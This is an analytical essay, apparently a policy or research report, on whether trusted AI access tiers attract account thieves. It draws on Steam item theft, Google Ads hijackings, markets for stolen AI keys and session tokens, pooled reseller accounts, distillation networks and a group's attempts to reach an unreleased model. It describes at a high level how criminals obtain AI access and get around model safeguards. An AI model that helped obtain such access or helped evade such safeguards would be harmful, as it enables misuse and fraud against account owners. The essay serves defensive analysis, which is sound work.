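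The threat of losing an account deters people much less when they no longer need the access. A tester who is changing careers loses almost nothing if the company closes the account. Some of these people will not ask what the renter intends, or will believe a false story about it. A hardware key would not stop them from renting out the account, because they can hand over the key.

Someone who buys a dormant company can keep its name and its approved workspace, and its registration, website and old client references may all be genuine. A rule against sharing accounts may not cover the sale, because no individual has lent anyone a password, but a rule like Amazon's, which requires the owner to report a change of control, would. Paper records can also describe a company that barely exists. Reuters found that one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers had registered its headquarters at an address that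 did not exist, and that more than half of its ads broke the rules on deception.

An employee who rents out a company seat is renting out trust that the employer earned. This makes detection somewhat easier, because the employer didn't agree to the deal and could lose its own approval. An administrator who sees activity on a colleague's seat while the colleague is on holiday has a good reason to report it. The employer is much less help if its managers rent out the seats, as the Chinese agencies did with their accounts.

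The approved person might also keep the account and ask questions for somebody else. The company would see the same person using the same device in the usual way, so it could notice the arrangement only if the questions did not fit the work the person had described when applying. Advertising agencies do much the same thing when they run campaigns for clients, which is normal business unless the client is a fraud.

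## Do more trusted accounts attract more thieves?

Thieves seem to prefer accounts that let them do more. The best evidence comes from advertisers' accounts at Google and from Steam, a computer games shop where complaints of theft soared after users became able to trade valuable items. The size of the effect is unknown because the published figures mostly count complaints and losses rather than attempted thefts.

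Unlike someone who rents an account, a thief doesn't need a willing owner. The thief also gets the account's whole history immediately, however long the owner took to build it.

### The thief's calculation

The hypothesis is that, other things equal, giving an account more privileges leads to more frequent or more skilled attempts to steal it. A privilege here means anything valuable that the account lets its user do.

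Suppose a criminal can choose between two methods. Sending out fake sign-in pages in bulk costs 10 cents per target and works on one target in 100. Researching a target and deceiving them live costs $5 and works on one in five. If a stolen account sells for $2, both methods lose money, since the bulk method brings in 2 cents per target and the careful one brings in 40 cents. If a new privilege raises the price to $40, the bulk method makes a profit of 30 cents per target and the careful one makes $3. The privilege has made theft profitable and the careful method the better choice.

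This assumes that the criminal knows which accounts have the privilege. If only one account in four has it and they all look alike from the outside, an account is worth $11.50 on average, which makes the bulk method barely profitable and the careful method unprofitable. Hiding the privilege therefore discourages careful attacks, but it gives criminals a reason to attack every account, including the three in four without the privilege.

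Good evidence for the hypothesis would be a rise in theft attempts after a service added a privilege and changed nothing else, or more attempts on privileged accounts than on otherwise similar ones. A drop in attempts after the privilege became useless to thieves would also support it. Such clean comparisons are rare because services gain users and tighten sign-in while they add features.

### Item trading on Steam

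Steam's users own virtual items, such as decorated weapons for *Counter-Strike*, that other players will buy with real money. In 2011 Valve, which runs Steam, let users trade these items with one another. Trading gave millions of existing accounts something a thief could quickly move elsewhere and sell, so its introduction is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question.

Valve (2015) wrote that since trading began, theft had "increased twenty-fold as the number one complaint from our users". GamesIndustry.biz's *77,000 Steam accounts hacked each month* describes this as a rise in complaints, which fits the wording better than the twenty-fold rise in theft that people sometimes quote.

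Complaints probably rose faster than attempts did. Valve used to replace stolen items by creating duplicates, so victims had a good reason to report a theft. Valve (2016) conceded that this also rewarded people who faked a hijacking. Steam was also gaining users, but even if its audience had tripled over those four years, complaints per user would have risen almost sevenfold. Better reporting is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

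By December 2015, thieves were taking over and emptying about 77,000 accounts a month, and Valve said the number was still growing. Kotaku Australia's *Valve Says ‘Practically Every Active’ Steam Account Is Worth A Hacker’s Time* (2015) compared this with a daily peak of just under 10.4 million users online at once. Many more people use Steam over a month than at its busiest moment, so thieves were taking over fewer than one in 135 active accounts each month. Valve gave no comparable figure from before trading began.

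Valve's description of the victims suggests that the attacks were skilled. The company found professional players and experienced item traders among the victims. It had previously believed that careful users were safe and that thieves caught mainly newcomers who shared passwords or clicked on suspicious links. A handful of hackers had become an organised network, and some of its members would keep trying to get into an account for months before they succeeded.

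Valve didn't say what share of the victims were experienced, and the complaints that get noticed come from well-known players. But its explanation matches the calculation above. Almost every active account now held items worth stealing, so attacking everyone was profitable, even though careless users were still the easiest targets.

### Taking the profit out of theft

Valve considered ending trading but decided this would be bad for users, who liked giving items to friends. It also rejected requiring two-factor authentication, a second check at sign-in, for everyone who traded, because some users had no mobile phone. Instead it tried to stop thieves from moving stolen items.

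From December 2015, users could trade without delay only if Valve's phone app, the Steam Guard Mobile Authenticator, had been active on their account for at least seven days. Otherwise Steam held the items for up to three days, which gave the owner time to notice a theft and cancel the trade. Valve built its own app to show the real contents of a trade on the phone, because a thief who controlled the victim's computer could display one trade and submit another, and a code from a generic app would not have prevented this.

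People who had been friends on Steam for at least a year waited only one day. This shorter wait is a small example of history-based access within a defence against theft. Thieves can't create a year-old friendship on the day they break in, but they could use an existing one if they also controlled the friend's account.

In March 2016 Valve raised the three-day hold to 15 days, because people who rarely signed in were still failing to notice thefts. It applied the same delay to sales on Steam's own market, where thieves had been able to sell a victim's items quickly, and it stopped replacing stolen items.

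By then about 95 percent of daily trades used the app, and as many trades were taking place as ever. Valve called the app "even more effective than we'd hoped" but did not publish a new count of thefts. The 95 percent is a share of trades, not accounts, so a small number of busy traders could account for much of it. The figures show that the people who traded most accepted the extra step, but not how many thieves gave up.

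Even a new count of thefts would have been hard to interpret, because holding the items made a stolen account less valuable while the app made the account harder to rob. If thefts had fallen by half, Valve could not have told how much of the drop came from fewer attempts and how much from more attempts failing.

Theft continued. PC Gamer's *Steam will let you reverse your last 7 days of CS2* reported that in July 2025 Valve gave *Counter-Strike* players a way to reverse the last seven days of trades on their accounts. Dust2.us' *CS2 skins market begins to rebound after $615 million dip* reported that the total market value of the game's items had just reached almost $5.13 billion, then fell by $615 million, or 12 percent, within about a week. Analysts mainly blamed the new feature, since buyers worried that a seller could take the money and then recall the item. In June 2026, *Hackers Are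 Exploiting Steam Workshop and Waifu Wallpapers to Steal Accounts* (Laguna, 2026) described a campaign that hid malicious software in animated wallpapers to steal Steam logins.

An account can therefore attract thieves for more than a decade, as long as its owner has something they can sell. Valve's rules seem to have made each theft less rewarding, but the total value of the items in users' accounts was still very large by 2025.

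### Google's limits on unfamiliar advertisers

Steam made trading available to its users in general, so its case is evidence about valuable accounts more than trusted ones. Google's advertising accounts are closer to the AI case because Google treats advertisers differently according to their record.

Google announced a "get-to-know-you period" in *Our new policy to help guide advertisers and build trust with users* (2023). According to Google's (2023) notice to advertisers, from November 2023 it could limit how often it showed ads from advertisers it did not consider "qualified". The first limits covered ads that mention a brand whose relationship to the advertiser is unclear, such as an ad from an unknown firm that appears when someone searches for an airline. Google started extending the limits to YouTube in September 2024.

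Google's *Limited ad serving* lists factors Google considers, including the account's maturity, its history of following the rules, user reports and whether the advertiser has verified its identity. Google doesn't publish the weights or say how long an advertiser will have to wait.

Qualified status can be worth a great deal. In Search Engine Land's *Limited Ad Serving*, John Horn, who runs an advertising agency, describes a client with a $3 million account. The client was an authorised retailer for several large brands, with contracts to prove it. After Google limited the account, its ads appeared 350,000 times a month, down from 800,000, and the agency needed seven months to get the limit removed. Horn's agency helps advertisers who have trouble with Google, so it probably sees the worst cases.

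Horn also finds that Google limits new accounts more often, but has limited some accounts with years of history and millions of dollars in spending. An old account is therefore more likely to be useful to a thief than a new one, but Google may still limit it.

### Stealing established advertisers

Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* (January 2025) described criminals who bought Google search ads that imitated Google's advertising service. Advertisers who clicked on the ads and tried to sign in gave the criminals their passwords. The criminals then added themselves as administrators of the victims' accounts and spent the accounts' budgets, partly on more of the fake ads.

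Some of the stolen accounts already had hundreds of legitimate ads running, and one belonged to a well-known Taiwanese electronics company. The researchers reported more than 50 fraudulent ads from one group within a few days, but the group always had at least one running. Google had received 30 reports about one advertiser whose account was still active. Malwarebytes, which sells software that blocks such ads, estimated that the operation had probably affected thousands of Google's customers, and believed that the thieves planned to sell many of the accounts.

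The fake ads used Google's name without any real connection to Google, and the 2023 policy limits such ads from unfamiliar advertisers. A new account would probably have had trouble showing them widely, while an established one had a better chance. This is an inference, as Malwarebytes did not connect the thefts with the policy. The thieves would have wanted stolen accounts even if Google treated old and new accounts identically, because they were spending someone else's money.

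Established advertisers usually have both a budget and a history, so it is hard to tell which attracts thieves. Reports of hijacking grew in the year or two after Google began limiting unfamiliar advertisers, but nobody can know whether the policy contributed without a count of attempts from before November 2023.

There is better evidence that thieves choose accounts by value. For *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers*, AdExchanger interviewed two agency buyers and a consultant whose systems criminals had broken into in December 2024. At one agency, which ran accounts for many brands, the intruders targeted the accounts with the most money and those where new campaigns would be least noticeable. One interviewee thought the speed and care of the work showed that a person was making the choices.

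That choice came after the break-in, so it doesn't show that the richest accounts had attracted the thieves to this agency. A later campaign does show thieves choosing their targets in advance. AdExchanger's *Google Ad Buyers Are (Still) Being Duped By Sophisticated Account Takeover Scams* reports Google's warning that criminals in Vietnam used fake job listings to reach freelance and part-time ad buyers. The criminals picked these people because their work gave them access to advertisers' accounts, as the hypothesis predicts.

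For the same article, AdExchanger interviewed three agencies that had lost control of accounts between August and October 2025. Two said the thieves had spent millions of dollars, and the third put its losses below $1 million. They spoke anonymously because they feared annoying Google. Google told AdExchanger it secures compromised accounts, restores access and issues credits as necessary.

Journalists have continued to report account thefts. In November 2025, Search Engine Land covered a wave of thefts of manager accounts, which let an agency control all its clients' advertising from one place. One agency reported losing "tens of thousands" within 24 hours. Search Engine Roundtable's *Secure Your Google Ads Account Against The Rise In Hijackings* (2026) described about a year of increasing complaints. These are journalists' impressions, and press attention can encourage more victims to come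 forward.

### Signs of greater skill

The newest campaign takes much more effort per victim than a bulk mailing. *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported on criminals who invented advertising products for well-known AI assistants. Researchers at the security company Island found that each fake product had its own brand and sales pitch. One appeared a little over a week after Meta launched the AI agent it imitated.

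A visitor who clicked "Connect" saw a convincing fake sign-in window for Google, Meta, TikTok or Okta, a service that companies use to manage staff logins. A human operator watched each visitor's progress and tried the stolen password on the real service at the same time. If the service required a code or a tap on a phone, the operator made the fake window request the same thing.

In the earlier example, the careful method was profitable only when the account was valuable enough. Someone who guides one victim at a time is similarly betting that an advertiser's account is worth the effort. The case shows a skilled attack on valuable accounts but includes no comparison with less valuable ones. The same criminals could run live operations against ordinary bank customers. The platform also promoted fake refunds, so advertisers may have been only part of its business.

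In Search Engine Land's *Google Ads MCC hacked?*, Reva Minkoff describes how hackers took over her marketing agency's manager account at midnight on 5 January, although it had two-factor authentication. They had tried two employees' email accounts that night before succeeding with a third. Minkoff later learned that they had controlled the third email account for months, had set up their own second factor on it, and had stayed signed in for more than two months.

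Minkoff concludes that the attack was targeted. Three attempts at one company on one night support this, but the hackers could also have been working through a long list of stolen logins that happened to include three colleagues. The months of waiting are stronger evidence, because someone after quick money from an ordinary email account would have little reason to delay. The hackers spent only about $100 on ads, but they also attempted half-million-dollar charges on two clients' credit cards, which the card companies refused.

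### Thieves who take what is easy

Much account theft seems to have nothing to do with privilege. *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime* (Lykousas, Koutsokostas and colleagues, 2021) covers 64,726 products offered in spring 2020 by vendors who advertised on hacking forums. The vendors categorized 52,850 of them as accounts. The median price across all the products was $5, and accounts made up a smaller share of the more expensive listings.

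A criminal who sells an account for $5 can't spend hours stealing it. This suggests that thieves rely on volume, collecting whatever passwords they can get and sorting through them later. The data are limited because "account" was the default label and vendors also used it for other things, and some of the accounts may not have been stolen. Sellers of more valuable accounts may also prefer to sell privately.

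Even thefts of valuable accounts often succeeded because somebody made an easy mistake. One of AdExchanger's sources approved a sign-in request from Brazil, thinking the office network had reported the wrong location. Minkoff's intruders got in through a junior employee who had unnecessary administrator rights. Thieves can aim for a valuable account and still take the easiest way in, so these examples do little to refute the hypothesis.

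A more serious complication is that trusted accounts may be better protected. According to Google's security advice, agencies can set sign-in rules for every advertiser they manage, and Google now lets them require a second administrator to approve major changes. AI companies can also require stronger sign-in, as OpenAI does for verified defenders. If privileged accounts are much harder to steal, thieves could try more often but succeed less.

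Suppose that in a year thieves try to steal 2 percent of a service's ordinary accounts and succeed one time in ten, so they take two accounts in every thousand. Suppose they also try to steal 10 percent of its privileged accounts but succeed only one time in a hundred, so they take one in every thousand. Thieves would then be targeting privileged accounts at five times the rate of ordinary ones, but anyone who counted only successful thefts would conclude that privilege made an account half as attractive.

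Theft data can also exaggerate how much thieves prefer large customers. A company that investigates thefts from its biggest customers more thoroughly will find more of them, even if thieves treat all customers alike. Most of what is known about stolen Google accounts comes from agencies with large budgets, which have staff to notice a theft and contacts in the press. A small shop that loses $80 of advertising credit is unlikely to appear in these reports.

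### From games and advertising to AI

The Steam case makes it likely that a valuable new privilege can cause more theft. The privilege came first, Valve identified a specific way thieves profited from it, and complaints rose too much for user growth to be a convincing explanation. The advertising cases show that criminals will choose people for their access and work hard to deceive them. But we can't tell from these cases how much of an account's appeal came from its age and trusted status and how much came from the money in it.

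AI access tiers might attract thieves less than game items or advertising accounts do. A *Counter-Strike* item has thousands of possible buyers, and almost any fraudster can use an advertising budget. Looser cybersecurity safeguards are valuable only to someone who wants the help they allow, or to a thief who can find such a person. But a buyer who wants that help may pay well, and an AI model's answer remains useful after the company closes the account. By contrast, a stolen advertising account loses most of its value to the thief when the bank or Google stops the spending.

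The effect should also depend on how much a tier changes. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue barely changed how many advanced security requests a model completed, while Daybreak Red changed it greatly. If the hypothesis is right, approval for Red should attract far more extra attempts than approval for Blue. But simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because Red's members are mostly businesses that attackers may have wanted to break into anyway.

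### What an AI company could measure

Unlike outsiders, AI companies can see failed attempts to steal accounts. They could count sign-ins with the right password that fail the second check, unexpected password reset requests, and session tokens that turn up on unfamiliar devices. Comparing the same accounts before and after approval would control for the other reasons attackers target security firms, but not for anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new wave of phishing.

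A company could test whether a tier attracts thieves by choosing at random who gets it first. Suppose it has just approved 4,000 people with similar jobs and gives a random half of them the new permissions a month before the rest. Both groups would need the same sign-in protection from the start. If thieves normally target 20 of every 1,000 accounts each month and the tier makes no difference, the company would expect about 40 attempts on each group. Eighty attempts on the group with the permissions would be strong evidence that the tier attracts thieves, but 50 could easily happen by chance.

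This comparison would work only for a large tier. It would show almost nothing in Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, which admits only small teams. The delay would also leave defenders in the second group for a month without tools the company had already decided they should have.

The random trial could miss the effect entirely if thieves can't tell which accounts have the permissions. They would then attack both groups equally, even if the tier had raised the number of attempts across the whole service. To check for this, the company would need to compare the change in total attempts after it launched the tier with the change over the same period on a similar service without a launch. Thieves could also learn who belongs to the tier from members' professional profiles, so the company could compare members who mentioned it there with those who didn't.

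Intruders' behavior after a break-in may be more informative than how often they try to break in. A thief who wanted free use of an AI model, as many buyers of stolen AI credentials do, would start using it. A thief who wanted the account's access tier would probably check what the account was allowed to do, or quickly ask for something that the ordinary safeguards refuse. The company could look for this difference in the records of accounts whose owners had reported a theft.

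It could also set up decoy accounts, some with a tier and some without, and let known thieves get their passwords. The company would control these accounts, so it could ensure that the supposedly privileged ones never gave a dangerous answer. If the thieves kept returning to the decoys that seemed to have a tier and abandoned the others, that would show they valued the tier. The company would learn less about the most careful criminals, whom it most needs to understand, because they might notice that an account's history looked invented.

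## What does the existing black market in AI accounts show?

Criminals already trade in ordinary AI accounts, often for 70 to 97 percent less than the official price. Most buyers seem to want cheap use of a model, or access from a country that the provider doesn't serve. Some use the accounts for crime. None of the best-documented cases is a confirmed sale or theft of an account in an approved tier such as Daybreak Red. The trade is therefore better evidence of how sellers could supply trusted accounts than of what buyers would pay for them.

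### Stolen keys

Much of the stolen supply consists of API keys, strings of characters that let a program use a model and charge the key's owner. Developers sometimes leave keys in public code by mistake, and thieves search for them automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys and passwords. A thief can use a working key or sell it. The provider will also attribute the thief's activity to the key's owner.

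Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers thefts of access to large language models that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Business Standard (2026) reported a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

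Thieves who work at that speed are using up the victim's credit before anyone notices. They show little interest in the victim's good standing, which a sudden flood of requests would put at risk. In several of Mandiant's cases, the company had no record of AI use to exploit because it had never turned on the AI services. The thieves turned them on after getting into the company's cloud account.

One slower campaign did benefit from the key owners' good reputations. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic found that the attacker's requests were harder to spot because they were mixed in with the owners' own. But the attacker had collected whatever keys people had exposed, and there is no sign that the attacker preferred those of long-standing customers.

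Criminals also sell one another tools that run on stolen keys. Bitsight, a security company, studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one seller offered an AI agent that searches other people's computers for security holes. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the searches. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

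Pogorelec writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training. A stolen key would not do that by itself, because anyone using it gets the same model and safeguards as its owner. The agent would need another way around refusals, or would have to limit itself to requests the model accepts. A key from a company with looser safeguards would be much more useful to the agent than an ordinary one.

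### Stolen session tokens

Malware called an infostealer can copy a session token from an infected computer, which lets the thief enter the account without a password or second factor. Stronger sign-in doesn't prevent this, because the thief steals the token after the owner has signed in.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* measured how common these tokens were in stolen files that criminals gave away on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid subscriptions. The files came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. They contained 561 different Anthropic tokens from 404 of the machines (about 7 percent), and 164 of those tokens had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services.

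Fewer than 164 Anthropic tokens may have been usable, since a service can cancel a token before it expires. The batch was also a free sample, and sellers probably keep their best data for paying customers. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google sign-ins, which were found on 4,144 machines and give access to Gmail as well as Gemini.

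Infostealers take tokens from whoever happens to install them, such as one victim in Okta's data who had downloaded an infected copy of a computer game. Thieves then use software to sort the stolen data and pick out the AI accounts. A thief could therefore steal indiscriminately and still end up with a few accounts that have special permissions.

### Farmed accounts and free credits

Some sellers can resell the free credit that AI and cloud companies give new customers, so they don't need to steal accounts. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examined a reseller that pooled accounts with $100 of credit each and charged customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Each account's credit would bring in $5 to $15, so the reseller profits if an account costs less than that. Phone verification costs only a few cents in many countries, though some providers also ask for a payment card.

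A mistake on the reseller's site revealed that it had 881 customers, 872 of them active. Another service, also with fewer than 1,000 customers, said its low prices came from startup credits. Anthropic offers startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credits, so one successful application could be worth hundreds of ordinary sign-ups.

Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register with an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from only 251 internet addresses, an average of more than 400 each. Okta's technical study dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, which would average about 93 a day, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) dates them to a single month of 2026, which would average about 3,500 a day. Okta doesn't say how many of them produced a working account.

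These farmers want new accounts because free credit comes with registration, and they have little reason to keep an account after spending its credit. The business that Okta describes therefore doesn't depend on account age, but the same farmers could let some accounts age if AI companies loosened safeguards for older ones.

One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account with the video company for $40, claiming it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. The offer was a scam, and a criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. The $40 price is therefore very weak evidence, but the seller's claim makes sense because a farmed account has no victim to complain.

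### Pooled accounts

Many buyers get access through a reseller without ever receiving an account. The reseller forwards their requests to an AI company through whichever of its accounts still works. Google's researchers call the services that do this with stolen keys "LLM Mixers". According to Sugue, one such service ran up almost $1 million in charges for a victim while selling unlimited use for about $60 a month.

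If $60 bought use worth $2,000 at official prices, a 97 percent discount, 500 customers would run up $1 million in charges in a month and pay the reseller only $30,000. The reseller can still profit because the victim pays for the models.

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six resellers with offices in one Beijing building who sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The American companies ban the use of these models in China, so the resellers' customers can't buy a subscription directly.

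Buyers take risks too. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Even an honest reseller can read every request, and some resellers sell the transcripts to AI developers. Someone planning a serious crime therefore has a good reason not to use a reseller.

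Pooling could also let many people use one trusted account. A reseller could use it only for requests that the AI refuses on other accounts, and charge extra for them. The account would then receive an odd mix of dangerous questions from unrelated customers, which should make it easier to detect, but by then the customers would have some of their answers.

### Accounts used to copy models

Some of the largest known networks of fraudulent AI accounts served companies that wanted to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it covertly with Claude. Anthropic first described such campaigns in February 2026 and reported more in September.

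| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Activity that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days |

Adding up the accounts would give a misleading total, because some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests for Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check its logs.

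Use per account varied widely between campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If Moonshot spread its 300,000 requests evenly over its 5,380 accounts, each one sent about six a day, which an ordinary user could easily do.

Moonshot's requests came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. An account in such a network could build up a varied record of ordinary work without anyone faking it. If it survived for a year, its owner would have an aged account as a by-product. Anthropic closes many of these accounts, but those that send a low volume of ordinary requests are harder to detect.

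When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. This is good evidence that whoever ran the accounts kept a reserve.

### What the buyers want

Price is the most obvious motive, since a stolen key spares an attacker the large bill for running AI agents day and night. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that cheap access gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders who pay full price. 龙 summarised the interview for Chinese readers in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*.

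Location is another strong motive for buyers. Okta found that Chinese-language offers seemed to outnumber English-language ones and operate on a much larger scale. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* had already described sales of stolen access to people in sanctioned countries and people banned by their providers.

An account that appears to be in a permitted country can be enough to get AI help with sensitive research, even if it is not a trusted account. Anthropic describes banning the accounts of two research projects on toxins in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. Its biology filters had let most of the work through by design, because they block help with known biological weapons rather than all research that could cause harm.

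The evidence that buyers want looser safeguards is weaker. Fixed Intel reposted an analysis by Flare, a security company, of hundreds of posts in online fraud communities. Many offered discounted subscriptions, bundles of AI tools, or access that supposedly removed the platform's usual limits. Sellers who promise to remove limits may mean more messages rather than fewer refusals, and they may be lying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers seek "premium tier access", but they want it to get past usage limits, and anyone can buy a premium subscription without a security review.

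Pogorelec reports that in Bitsight's study of criminal forums, getting models to ignore their rules was the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters over the study period. Discussion of open-weight models also rose sharply. Buyers can run these models on rented servers, where no AI company checks their requests or bans their accounts, and some forum members remove the built-in refusals themselves. Bitsight counted mentions rather than purchases, so curiosity could explain some of the growth.

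In February 2026, Google described an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Criminals who can buy access to such a service, or run an open-weight model, have less reason to pay for an account with a good record.

Zhipu's behaviour also suggests that some people will switch to another model, including one from another provider, before they look for a trusted account. Anthropic says the company tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards made the attempt less effective. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. This is only one case, and Zhipu may have had no approved account within reach.

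### What the prices mean

Prices vary with the product and how the seller obtained it. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that resold hijacked access at a smaller discount than most. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes an advertisement for shared ChatGPT Plus accounts, which customers would use alongside the original owners. Those owners might have been victims who hadn't noticed or people who had agreed to share.

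| What the seller offered | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97 percent off | 龙 |
| Subscriptions and bundles of use | 70 to 90 percent off | Okta |
| Claude through accounts with free credit | 85 to 95 percent off | Okta |
| An open-weight model through a reseller | 95 percent off | Pogorelec |
| Hijacked access through a marketplace | 40 to 60 percent off | Techzine |
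| A shared ChatGPT Plus account | $6.99 for a month or $34.99 for a year | eSentire |

These are advertised prices, and the discount may not be real if the seller substitutes a worse model. The open-weight model's price may not reflect theft, since anyone can run such a model without its developer's permission. The 97 percent discount was the largest that Google's analysts saw, so the typical discount was probably smaller.

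None of the offers in the table lists a separate price for an older account, and the clearest markup for age that DomainTools recorded was on an X account. There is no public price for an approved security-tier account, and the prices of ordinary accounts are a poor guide to what such an account would sell for.

The official price limits what a seller can charge for an ordinary account, because few people who can subscribe for $200 a month will pay a criminal more than that. A buyer in a blocked country might pay more, but resellers also compete with one another. Someone OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak Red can't get it from OpenAI at any price, so what they would pay a seller depends on how much they want the help and what else they could use. They might pay thousands of dollars, or nothing if an open-weight model is good enough.

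### Guaranteed replacements

Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the AI company bans the first one. 龙 reports this from the Google interview, and the advertisement for shared ChatGPT accounts included a one-month replacement guarantee. Such promises suggest that sellers either have spare accounts or can get them quickly. But a dishonest seller can make the promise without intending to keep it, so the guarantees are weaker evidence of spare accounts than Alibaba's move to a second pool.

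A seller can cheaply guarantee to replace banned accounts when accounts are interchangeable. Suppose AI companies ban 30 percent of the accounts a seller delivers, including replacements, and the seller replaces every banned account. The seller then needs an average of 1.43 accounts per customer. If each account costs $2 to obtain, the guarantee adds 86 cents to the cost of a sale.

The same guarantee on three-year-old accounts would require about 43 spare three-year-old accounts for every 100 customers. A seller couldn't register these after the bans, so they would have to come from old stock or theft. Guarantees on aged accounts would therefore be much stronger evidence of a large reserve than guarantees on ordinary accounts, if customers really received their replacements.

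### Attempts to reach restricted models

Criminals have tried to get access to models they couldn't buy. Anthropic says some groups look for a way in through AI vendors, organisations that test models, and trusted access programmes. Its most detailed case is a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies.

The group tricked a vendor's automated testing system into revealing API keys for several AI companies. It then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen approaches. Anthropic says all of them failed and the group never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

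The case supports the idea that restricted access attracts skilled attackers, since the group changed its targets and worked hard to reach one model. But thieves might want an unreleased model for many reasons, including its resale value or the publicity. An account in a trusted tier may attract them less, because it usually offers fewer refusals from a model that many others can already use.

The same group also created fake accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, got them through identity checks, and saved them for later. It also had a way to capture the sessions of real people as they verified themselves. These were not AI accounts, and an application for Daybreak Red requires much more than a passport. Still, the group was interested in restricted AI models and had experience collecting verified accounts, and an AI company should take that combination seriously when it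 designs an access tier.

The lack of a confirmed sale or theft from an approved tier is only weak evidence that none has happened. The programmes are new and have far fewer members than the ordinary services. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its report, and investigators who search forums will miss private arrangements between acquaintances. Members may also not know that someone has copied their session token. An advertisement for an approved account wouldn't settle the question, as the seller of the $40 account shows. Confirmation would probably have to come from the AI company, which can match a login to a tier.

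### How history-based access would change the trade

The stolen data that Okta examined helps show what would happen if AI companies began trusting accounts because of their age. Suppose one Claude user in 10,000 belonged to a tier valuable enough to steal. A thief would expect 0.04 such users among the 404 machines with Anthropic tokens, and would need about 25 batches of that size to expect one. The tokens might also have expired by then.

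If Anthropic instead loosened safeguards for every account more than a year old, and half of its users' accounts were that old, the same batch would contain about 200 trusted accounts, roughly 80 of them with unexpired tokens. The real share of older accounts could be different, and infected machines may not be typical. But a rule that covers a large share of customers would turn much of the existing stolen supply into trusted accounts as soon as it took effect, with no extra work by the thieves.

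## When does a waiting period deter an attacker?

A waiting period works best against attackers who need many accounts and make little from each one. It does much less to stop an attacker who needs only one account. Thieves avoid the wait by taking accounts that have already passed it.

### Why newcomers pay

Services distrust new accounts partly because their owners may have misbehaved under earlier ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members are paired at random each round. Two members who cooperate earn one point each. If only one cheats, the cheat earns two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see how each member has behaved under their current name, but anyone can switch to a new name for free.

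If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everybody except those who had just cheated, and cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. This rule fails when members can change names freely, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established members will cheat them part of the time. Established members would then lose so much by starting again that they would rather keep their names and behave.

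The burden of a waiting period falls on honest newcomers. An earlier version of the paper, Friedman and Resnick (1999), includes a formula for the loss. If a tenth of the members leave each round and newcomers replace them, the average member earns about 9.5 points over a lifetime instead of 10. No stable arrangement does much better once the community is large and people sometimes cheat by mistake. Veterans must be far enough ahead of newcomers that nobody wants to start again, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to move points from newcomers to veterans.

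A waiting period is a more wasteful kind of dues than letting veterans cheat newcomers, because the veterans gain something. When an AI service withholds a feature for a year, the new user loses a year's use of it and nobody gains. The service may learn something about the user in the meantime, but in this model a record is only a reason to behave well, not evidence of the user's character.

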